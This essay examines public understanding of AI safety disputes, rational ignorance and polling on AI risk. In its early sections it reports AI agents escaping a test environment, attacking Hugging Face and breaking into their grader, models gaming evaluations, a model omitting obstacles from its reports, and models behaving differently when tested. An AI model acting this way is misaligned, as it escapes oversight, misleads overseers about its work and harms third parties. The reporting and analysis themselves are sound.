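# Public understanding of technical AI safety disputes and citizen participation in policy debate

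## What the experts dispute and how citizens can take part

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend, and of the harm they could do otherwise. Much of the work concerns harms that already occur, such as fraud. The fiercest dispute is over whether systems more capable than people might slip out of human control and cause a catastrophe, up to the extinction of humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, who puts it at effectively zero. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers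 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high figures.

Legislators in a democracy have to set rules while experts still disagree, and they answer to voters, few of whom work in the field. The matter became pressing in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. A US Senate subcommittee heard testimony on the danger at the end of that month. In October, the New York City Council questioned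 representatives of four AI companies under oath, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

### Four technical questions

Technical questions are about how AI systems behave or will behave, and evidence could in principle settle them. Most of the dispute is about four of these questions.

Experts dispute whether capable AI systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend. The obvious example is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with the task, and they tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agents had goals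 of their own, because OpenAI had set them to get a high score and breaking into the grader is a way to get one. On that reading, the company wrote a poor test and secured it badly. But worried researchers mean much the same thing by an unintended goal, since the makers wanted the task done and the system went for the score. The two sides disagree about whether this tendency will persist in systems that can do far more damage.

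Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, in which they reward some outputs over others a great many times. It is an open question whether this can remove unwanted behaviour or only make it rarer. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models collect a high score without doing the task. Its figures, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* takes from TechCrunch, range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide range suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal, though the figures do not separate the effect of training from other differences between models. It is also unclear whether the remaining 0.8% can be eliminated. OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-6.2, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results much like the previous model's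 on most tests of whether behaviour matches the makers' intentions, but the new version was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

Tests may not reveal a dangerous system before its release if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The International AI Safety Report (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that some models now can. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models it examined responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in comparable real use, the reverse of what people usually fear. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). How the models interpreted the test seems to have mattered most. They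 succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The study covered few models, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Even so, the result makes it harder to take a safety score at face value, since a model may be either more or less safe in use than its score suggests.

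The remaining dispute is about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, gave the Senate subcommittee a personal guess of about a 50% chance that AI systems will carry out the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Each generation of systems could then build the next, faster than people could follow. The International AI Safety Report, however, calls current performance "jagged", because systems that win medals at mathematics still fail at some tasks that look simple. This is probably the hardest of the four questions for an outsider to check, because a forecast for 2028 provides nothing to inspect until the date is close, unlike an attack on a website, which leaves records.

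The most serious warnings about AI depend on four things all happening: systems acquire unintended goals, training fails to remove them, tests miss them, and capabilities grow before anyone finds a remedy. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the outcome. Someone who thinks each step is 90% likely, given the steps before it, would put the probability of all four at about 66%, while someone who thinks each is 50% likely would put it at about 6%. This example greatly simplifies how researchers reason and leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, but it helps explain why expert estimates vary so widely.

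### Questions of value and of trust

Even if experts agreed on the size of the risk, people would still have to decide what to do about it. That is a value question, about what is worth risking, for whom, and who may decide, and no experiment on an AI system will answer it. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, and he continued to run a company that builds AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' course to Russian roulette. A reader who accepts Amodei's estimate could still agree with either man about whether the companies should continue.

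Who bears the risk matters as much as its size. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI would harm some people who are ill now. But a catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to the risk, many of them in countries that have no AI industry and no say over those elsewhere.

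Questions of trust depend partly on facts, but these are facts about companies and governments rather than the technology. In September 2026 six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that the heads of technology companies cannot reliably police themselves, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. A person can consistently think AI systems are manageable but distrust the people who manage them, or trust those people but doubt that the systems are manageable.

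Anthropic's pause in training involves all of these issues. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he also asked for a law that would let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems.

Whether to pause AI development is partly a technical question. Amodei holds that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent studying much more capable models, could greatly reduce the risk. People who doubt that training can ever remove unintended goals will expect less from the extra time, and people who expect progress to stall anyway will see no need for it.

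Part of the dispute is about values. A pause in AI development delays medicines as well as dangers. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, warned in September that hasty regulation would lose "the race to China". His warning includes both a forecast and a view about which outcome is worse.

The rest of the dispute is about trust. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work, and Amodei concedes that smaller-scale internal research continues. The company had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement. Outsiders have to take the company's word for most of this, which is why Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside every leading company. A legally required pause would raise further doubts about whether foreign rivals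 would comply and whether officials would use the power well. A citizen's yes or no to a pause covers all these questions at once, so nobody can tell which of them decided the answer.

### How far specialists share a vocabulary

Field's survey suggests that even the technical part of the debate may lack a settled language for citizens to learn. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academic researchers and 16% worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, or ten people at most, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

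Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and certain answers tended to go together. One cluster, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", includes the beliefs that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems with the belief that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Some 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge. The clusters are based on correlations between answers, so they do not show that specialists fall into two separate camps.

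Most of the experts (78% in Field's summary, 77% in the detailed results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet many did not know the concepts safety researchers use to argue for that concern. The best example is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goal. A program set to win at chess and a program set to run a factory would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more computing power. If the idea is right, a system could develop a drive towards self-preservation that no one put there, which bears directly on the question of unintended goals. Field's summary says that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. The detailed results show slightly more familiarity, since 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or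 had only heard of it.

Field suspects that some scepticism about the risks comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. However, the correlation was −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry have more reason to read the literature. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, which barely changed their opinions. The response rate was about 10%, so self-selection (bias from people choosing whether to take part) may also have distorted the percentages.

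The gap in vocabulary is harder to explain away, and it exists on both sides, since the safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning methods. When a professor of machine learning dismisses a danger on television, a lay viewer cannot assume that the professor has encountered the argument for it, and a safety researcher who insists on the danger may know less about how engineers build current systems. Waiting for the specialists to agree may not help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the disagreement to last because financial interests distort the debate and the participants differ in background, expertise and ideology.

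### The channels open to citizens

Citizens who want a say anyway can find one through seven main channels:

- In an election, voters choose representatives who will decide about AI along with everything else.
- An opinion poll records what a sample of people think, usually without briefing them first.
- At a hearing, an authority listens to witnesses or members of the public in open session, and the hearing is mandatory if the law obliges the authority to hold it before it decides.
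- Written comments let anyone respond to a proposed rule, as in the US procedure of notice and comment, under which an agency publishes the proposal, invites comments and must consider them.
- An advisory panel is a small appointed body, sometimes with lay members, that studies a question and advises an authority.
- A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that hears witnesses, deliberates for days and makes recommendations.
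- In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, and the participants need not produce a joint recommendation.

These channels demand very different amounts of work. The witnesses RTTNews names at the New York hearing were former researchers and company representatives, so most residents could only choose whether to watch. Someone who watched all of it and read the testimony afterwards would still have had one vote in the midterm elections of 3 November, and the candidates differed on many issues besides AI.

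## Why learning the technical arguments may not pay

A voter who spends a week studying the AI safety dispute has one vote, the same as a neighbour who ignores it. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs used this fact in an influential explanation of why voters know so little about politics. He called the result rational ignorance, which means not learning about an issue because the effort outweighs the expected benefit. If he was right, most citizens have no reason, as voters, to study how developers train and test AI systems, however much depends on the outcome of the dispute.

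### Downs's argument

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) starts from the premise that information takes time to absorb, even when it is free, and that this time has other uses. A rational person, by which Downs means only someone who pursues her goals efficiently, keeps learning as long as she expects the next piece of information to improve her decision enough to justify the time and money needed to get it.

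Information helps a voter choose the party that would do more for her, but she benefits from that choice only if her own vote changes the result. The value of the information is therefore the difference between life under one party and life under the other, multiplied by the pivotal probability, the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome. That probability is tiny in a large electorate. In a passage of the book that Cafe Hayek (2017) reprints, Downs describes the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". He concludes that the return from voting correctly is close to nothing, however much the voter would lose if the wrong party won.

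Downs expects voters to pick up some information without special effort, from small talk, the newspaper at the barber's or the car radio, so he treats it as free. An American could easily have learned this way that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Downs's argument is about further effort, such as reading a safety report to find out whether training can remove the behaviour.

He allows that a rational person might make the effort if she enjoys being well informed, expects a very close election, wants to influence other people's votes, or needs the information to lobby the government. Many people who follow the AI dispute closely probably fit one of these descriptions.

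Most citizens would be better off if the electorate were well informed, because the government would then have to follow policies that served voters or lose office. But each citizen benefits from those policies whether or not she studies, and she cannot bring them about alone if nobody else does. So each citizen leaves the studying to others. States solve similar problems by compulsion, which is how they pay for national defence. Downs thinks compulsion would fail here because it is hard to measure how well informed a person is, people disagree about what a citizen should know, and the intrusion would probably do more harm than good. Democracies have done little more than require young people to take civics lessons.

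### An example with assumed numbers

The argument fits into one line. Learning pays if

p × r × q × B > C

where

- p is the pivotal probability,
- r is the degree to which the election decides AI policy, from 0 to 1,
- q is how much study raises the voter's chance of choosing the better side,
- B is the stake, meaning how much more the better policy is worth to her than the worse one, and
- C is the cost of learning.

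The factors r and q adapt Downs's reasoning to a single issue, which an election only partly settles and which remains partly unclear even after study.

Only one of the five quantities, p, has a respectable estimate. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated it from poll-based forecasts made a week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need that state to win the electoral college by the chance that its vote would then be tied. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election.

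The remaining numbers are assumptions. The election decides 5% of AI policy (r = 0.05), and 40 hours of study raises a voter's chance of choosing the better side by ten percentage points (q = 0.1). The better policy is worth $10,000 to each person, and the voter values her time at $20 an hour, so learning costs $800.

For a selfish voter the expected return is about $0.0000008, less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. No plausible stake would make the study worthwhile, since B would have to reach $9.6 trillion for her to break even. Even if she were certain that the wrong policy would kill her and valued her life at $10 million, 40 hours of study would be worth less than a tenth of a cent to her. For such a voter, Downs's claim that the size of the loss makes no difference holds up well.

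For someone who values 340 million fellow citizens as much as herself, the return on studying is about $283 if the stake is $10,000 a person, which is still below the cost. If the stake is $1 million a person, the return is about $28,000, or 35 times the cost. The break-even stake is roughly $28,200 a person.

This makes the reasoning circular, because a voter needs some opinion about the danger before she can tell whether forming one is worth her time, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. Suppose again that a life is worth $10 million. A policy that cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 a person, and the unselfish voter would gain about $2,800 from studying. If the policy cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point, she would gain about $28. A voter would expect the one-point cut, and so should study, if she read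 the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% as a risk of death and thought good policy could remove a fifth of it. A voter who shares LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero has no reason to examine the arguments that might change her mind, at least as far as catastrophe is concerned.

She can partly avoid this circularity by averaging over her uncertainty. If she sees a 3% chance that the stake is $1 million a person, and otherwise counts it as nothing, the average is $30,000 and studying is just worth her time, but at 2% it is not. Few people who haven't studied the subject could say confidently whether their own estimate is closer to 2% or 3%. And if a small chance of an enormous stake is reason enough to study AI, it is also reason to spend another 40 hours each on pandemics and nuclear war.

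The value of q is also open to dispute. Specialists who have worked on AI for years disagree about it, so 40 hours of study might improve a lay voter's judgement by one percentage point rather than ten, which would cut every return above to a tenth. Studying could even make her judgement worse if she spent the week reading one side's material, since Downs expected people who want to persuade voters to supply only the facts that favour their cause.

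### Voting on other people's behalf

The unselfish voter's calculation comes from a defence of voting as altruism. In a larger electorate each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives a short proof of the probability step, assuming only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Given the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, he shows that one vote's chance of deciding a contested single-level election is not much below one divided by the number of voters. So voting does more good than harm, roughly, when the better candidate's victory would benefit the average citizen more than voting inconveniences the voter.

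Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued for voting on altruistic grounds in *Vote for Charity's Sake* (2008). In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, the philosopher Adam Gibbons notes that one might extend their argument from voting to learning how to vote well. The extended argument requires higher stakes, however. In the worked example, the stake per person must be more than 35 times the cost of study, because the election only partly determines the policy and study only slightly improves the choice.

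The return from studying depends heavily on where the voter lives. Gelman and colleagues estimated that a vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 election. With the other assumptions unchanged, the unselfish voter there would gain $1,700 from studying, twice the cost. On the eve of the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance at 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania, which would raise her return to $8,500. In Oklahoma, a vote had practically no chance of changing the electoral college result, so she would have gained almost nothing from studying.

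Her return also depends on whose benefits she counts. An AI catastrophe would harm people outside the US too, and if the better American policy were worth $10,000 to each of the world's 8 billion people, her return at the average pivotal probability would be about $6,700. But few people value strangers as highly as themselves. If she gives each fellow citizen a tenth of the weight she gives herself, and foreigners none, the $283 falls to $28.

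Gibbons reports that Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman limit the altruistic case for voting to a small group of voters who know enough to tell which candidate is better. A vote for the worse candidate does expected harm on the same scale as the good it was meant to do. This objection is stronger against voting in ignorance than against studying first, but it means the whole case for study depends on q.

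An altruist also has to consider what else she could do with 40 hours. She could earn $800 and give it away, and if a charity would turn that money into several thousand dollars' worth of benefit, studying AI would have to do more good than the donation. For most people in safe states, the altruistic argument probably fails for this reason unless they already think the stakes are very high.

### Whether slightly informed voters can still choose well

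Downs inferred from each voter's ignorance that the election as a whole would fail. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, the working paper behind a 2006 article, Martinelli (2003) accepts that each voter in a large electorate will learn next to nothing, but denies that the result must therefore be no better than a coin toss.

In his model, voters choose between two options by majority. Some are partisans who always back the same side, and on average they split evenly between the two. The rest want whichever option is better but do not know which it is. Before voting, each of them can acquire a private hint that is right with probability ½ + x, at a cost c(x) that rises ever more steeply with x. A hint with x = 0 is worthless and costs nothing. Each of these voters acquires information until the cost of a little more equals its expected benefit, which depends on her chance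 of deciding the election.

As the electorate grows, x shrinks towards zero. What happens to the result depends on the cost of the very first scrap of information, c′(0), and on how fast that marginal cost begins to rise, c″(0):

- If c′(0) = 0 and c″(0) = 0, the probability that the better option wins approaches 1.
- If c′(0) = 0 and c″(0) is positive but finite, the probability approaches a value between ½ and 1, which is higher when voters care more about the result.
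- If c′(0) is above zero, or c″(0) is infinite, the probability approaches ½.

Martinelli works through a case with no partisans, in which choosing correctly is worth 1 to each voter and the cost function is c(x) = x³, which meets the condition for success. With 101 voters, each has only a 58% chance of being right, but the majority is wrong less than 5% of the time. With 1,001 voters, each has a 53% chance of being right, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If the cost function is x² instead, the majority is wrong about 26% of the time, and adding voters does not help.

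This happens because independent errors cancel. If each voter is slightly more than 50% likely to choose the better side, that side's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters times their edge over 50%, while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of the number of voters. The better side becomes nearly certain to win as the number of voters grows, as long as the individual edge shrinks more slowly than one over that square root.

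Some parts of the AI dispute may satisfy Martinelli's condition. Glancing at a news report of the Hugging Face attack takes almost no effort and gives voters some information about unintended goals. Martinelli finds that if voters get even a little useful information without effort, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the better option. But a person who wonders whether training can remove such behaviour may have to learn a lot of vocabulary before anything she reads helps her. The marginal effort of getting the first useful information, c′(0), is then above zero, and a large electorate does no better than chance.

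The model also depends on voters making their mistakes independently. Martinelli acknowledges that the analysis would change if voters used the same sources or talked to one another before the election. If a million people take the same misleading figure from one broadcast, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Another weakness of the model is that nearly all its large elections are very close, which preserves voters' incentive to learn. If 120 million people voted directly and each was equally likely to choose either side, one vote would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being decisive. The average chance that Gelman and colleagues estimated from actual forecasts, 1 in 60 million, is more than 4,000 times smaller. Real voters therefore have much less reason than the model's voters to put even a little effort into becoming slightly better informed.

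Heese, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, has since shown that the favourable result is not guaranteed even when the strict condition holds. The model in Heese, *On Political Information and Culture*, has the efficient outcome but also another equilibrium, a state in which no voter would gain by changing her behaviour alone. In this other equilibrium, voters learn so little that the option they favoured at the start almost certainly wins, whatever the facts are, unless the electorate begins exactly undecided. This happens because one voter's learning can make another's more worthwhile. When most people vote on their first impression, the expected margin is wide and a single vote is very unlikely to matter. If more of them responded to the facts, the margin could narrow and each vote could count for more.

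Applied to AI, this means that the public's inclination for or against strict regulation could determine whether a country adopts it, regardless of whether the danger is real. Heese suggests that campaigns that only supply facts may achieve little as long as citizens expect one another to stay uninformed. This is an interpretation of the model, and evidence from actual campaigns would have to confirm it.

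### Those who have good reason to learn

Some people can profit from information without casting a decisive vote. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have a little. The same reasoning applies to learning about policy. Suppose a company expects a proposed AI law to cost it $1 billion, and thinks a well-informed lobbying effort would reduce the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The effort is worth $1 million to the company, enough to pay for 50,000 hours of study at $20 an hour. The citizens who would benefit from the law might have more at stake in total, but each of them faces the selfish voter's calculation.

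Downs reached a similar conclusion about lobbyists. He thought it rational for them to spend money on influence, and for governments to give them more weight than their numbers warrant, because they can sway undecided voters. In his view, this happens even when everyone is honest, because wealth is unequal and information takes time and money to acquire.

Organisations with a large stake in AI policy also produce much of the information that other people get free. A company, or an advocacy group that employs people to study AI dangers, can pay for the report that a journalist later summarises on the radio. The report may mislead by what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. Rivals correct some of this because they have a motive to publish what was omitted. But they have less reason to publish facts that would embarrass all of them, and a casual listener may hear from only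 one of them.

### Beliefs that cost the believer nothing

Rational ignorance explains why people lack information, but not why some of them hold firm opinions without it. The economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain this in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Caplan, 2006) with his theory of rational irrationality. As Gibbons summarises it, the theory is that people lose more than they gain by being rational about politics. A person can get satisfaction from a belief whether or not it is true. She may die if she is wrong about the brakes on her car, but if she is wrong about AI policy, her mistaken vote almost certainly changes nothing, so she can keep whichever belief about the policy she likes best.

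On this account, some people might enjoy thinking that they have seen through the hype about AI, and others that they are among the few who see the catastrophe coming. Both would have a reason to avoid evidence, even when it is free. Gibbons cites research in which people gave up a chance to win money rather than read political views opposed to their own. The theory also helps explain motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's group or identity. Someone who reasons this way about politics is hardly harmed by her errors and may keep her friends' approval.

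If Caplan is right, Martinelli's result is less reassuring. Ignorant voters' errors cancel out when they guess independently, but when voters are all drawn to the same falsehood, a larger electorate makes their mistake more likely to prevail.

### Ignorance that nobody chose

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thinks that both theories misdescribe how people come to be ignorant. In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013), he argues that most voters believe their votes are likely to matter, so they cannot have decided against learning because they believed otherwise. He cites findings that 70% of American voters think their individual votes "really matter" and that 89% call influencing government policy an important reason for having voted. He adds that hardly any of his students had heard that one vote might make no difference.

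This evidence is weaker than he suggests. A person may tell a pollster that her vote matters because she feels part of a group whose votes matter together, and the altruistic argument shows that she isn't necessarily wrong to value a tiny chance of deciding the result. Gibbons offers somewhat better support for Friedman, from his later work, by noting that most people who decline to register don't say they do so because voting is futile.

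Friedman also argues that voters who pick a candidate must think they know enough to choose, so they cannot be deliberately under-informed by their own standards. In a Pew poll of July 2012, four months before the election, 90% of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69% said so about Mitt Romney. But someone who stops reading because another hour seems unlikely to change her vote would probably give the same answer. The poll does not show whether she was right about the extra hour or did not know what she was missing.

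Friedman's best argument is about information that people do not suspect exists. A person cannot decide that learning something isn't worth the effort without some idea of what there is to learn. Gibbons attributes this point to Anthony Evans and Friedman, who call the condition radical ignorance. It applies easily to AI, since most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. A citizen who has never heard that a system might resist being switched off has not weighed the effort of learning why. She may assume that people can unplug a misbehaving machine and that there is nothing more to find out.

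Friedman rejects Caplan's theory for a related reason. He says that people with fixed political opinions dismiss contrary evidence because they sincerely find it implausible, and that anyone who talks to them will notice this. Their sincerity doesn't refute Caplan's theory, though, because people can come to believe what suits them without being aware of it.

Gibbons argues that rational and radical ignorance can both exist, even in the same person. A voter who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic programme may choose not to look it up, but she has made no choice about academic debates she has never heard of. Gibbons adds that people respond to incentives unconsciously, so a person could stay ignorant because learning isn't worth the effort, even if she has never thought about it. This is plausible, but it makes the theories harder to test, because a person's own account of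 why she knows so little becomes weak evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

Friedman says it would count against him if voters tossed coins in the voting booth, since that would show they knew they were too ignorant to choose. This test is too demanding, because voters who know little about policy can choose by a party's general ideology instead, as Downs expected them to.

Comparing voters in different states looks more promising. If people learn more when their vote is more likely to decide the election, voters in Pennsylvania should know more than voters in Oklahoma. But campaigns also spend more where the race is close, so voters there receive more information whether or not they look for it. A group small enough for each vote to have a real chance of deciding the outcome would provide a cleaner comparison.

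Paying people to learn a set text does not distinguish between the theories either. Gibbons points out that the offer gives people who thought studying was a waste of time a reason to study, and also alerts people who did not know the material existed. Evans and Friedman concede that direct payment is the easiest case for incentives. So experiments that pay or require people to learn can show whether effort reduces ignorance, but not what caused the ignorance.

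A better experiment would vary the reward and the information separately. Researchers could offer some people money for judging AI policy well without telling them what to read. They could tell others that an argument called instrumental convergence exists, and offer them nothing. A third group could bet on the opinions they already hold, with no time to study. If only one of the theories were true, the results should look roughly like this:

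| Explanation | A reward for judging well, with no reading list | News that an argument exists, with no reward | A bet on present opinions, with no time to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | People search and learn | Little changes | Little changes |
| Rational irrationality | People give up comforting beliefs and begin to learn | People ignore or avoid unwelcome arguments | Opinions move towards the evidence people already have |
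| Radical ignorance | People search little, or miss what they do not know exists | Some people look it up | People bet confidently on what seems obvious |

The experiment would need a way to score judgements about AI policy, which is difficult while the experts disagree. Researchers could ask questions that will soon have definite answers, such as whether the next model will do better on a particular test, but these are easier than the questions that matter most. The results would probably also be mixed if Gibbons is right that different kinds of ignorance exist side by side.

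The subject may also simply be too hard. Gibbons thinks the complexity of the information matters more than whether people's ignorance is rational or radical. Paying someone can get her to memorise the number of senators, but no payment guarantees that she will correctly predict how a complicated system will respond to a new policy. If citizens who want to learn, and know what to read, still cannot tell the better AI policy from the worse, then q is close to zero and studying the arguments is not worthwhile, even for an altruist in Pennsylvania.

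## What the public knows about AI, and whether pay or obligation raises it

How much a week of study could improve a citizen's judgement depends partly on what she already knows. If she knows that developers shape a chatbot by training it, she can go straight to the question of whether training removes unwanted behaviour, but if she thinks programmers wrote its rules by hand, she has to correct that belief first. Surveys suggest that many Americans would need to learn more of the basics than they expect.

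### What people know about how AI works

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The survey was part of the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers researchers. Some 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, scoring 48% on average. The sample was not random, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

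The average score of 48% cannot fairly be compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because Rutgers does not state how it treated respondents who were unsure. If everyone had to choose an answer, the average respondent did no better than guessing. If people could say they were unsure, and this counted as a wrong answer, the same score could reflect some real knowledge. For example, if respondents were unsure about 30% of the statements, they would have been right about 48 of every 70 they did judge, or 69%.

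Comparing groups is more useful. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%, a lead of only one point. If unsure answers counted as wrong, even that lead could come from confident people guessing more often. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. She may be right, but people who already feel confident about technology may also use AI the most.

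In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But only 28% knew that a chatbot produces an answer by guessing which words should come next. 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer.

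The public did somewhat better on how chatbots learn to write. About 39% knew that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, and frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know this. A third thought programmers had written down rules for chatbots to follow. About half knew that AI can make things up.

These errors are a problem for Martinelli's hopeful result about large electorates, which holds only if voters make their mistakes independently. If people had guessed at random among the four descriptions of how a chatbot answers, about 25% would have chosen each one, but nearly half the public chose the same wrong one. The mistake is understandable, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

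How people think AI works could also affect their views on safety. Someone who pictures a database has little reason to wonder whether the system might pursue a goal. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules may expect them to delete a bad one, or may suspect that the company put it there on purpose. None of these people would ask whether training can remove bad behaviour.

### What people think about the danger

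Most Americans have at least heard of the dispute. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

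Other polls that autumn had similar results. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. A third of those asked saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

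None of these questions tests what people know about the safety dispute. The Rutgers and Searchlight questions are about AI in general and how chatbots work, and the autumn polls measure opinions. Pollsters could write a fair test even though the experts disagree, because some facts are settled. They could ask whether any AI models can now recognise that they are being tested, or whether OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. They could also ask whether people have heard of instrumental convergence, as Field asked the specialists.

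Without such a test, the opinions are hard to interpret, because "high risk" has no number attached to it. Two respondents who both accept the AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably disagree about whether to call that risk high or low.

The wording of a question also affects which concern appears strongest. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the US must develop it faster than China. Yet when the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important and only 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. A politician who opposes a pause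 could therefore accurately quote the CBS News result on China, while one who supports a pause could accurately quote the Reuters/Ipsos result.

### Whether people hold the opinions they report

Some respondents may have no opinion. In the 1960s the American political scientist Philip Converse studied people who answered the same political questions several times over a few years. Many of them switched sides, and often switched back, for no apparent reason. He concluded that they never had an opinion on these questions and picked an answer because an interviewer asked for one. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

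Steady poll results do not rule this out. If a thousand people each toss a coin twice, about half get heads each time, but about half get a different result the second time. Real changes of mind can also cancel out in the total. In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans with confidence in AI stayed at 46% while Democrats and Republicans swapped places as the more confident party.

The best check is to ask the same people again. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives results for 1,241 adults who answered in both February–March and June–July. Their two answers about AI's likely effect on the US had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

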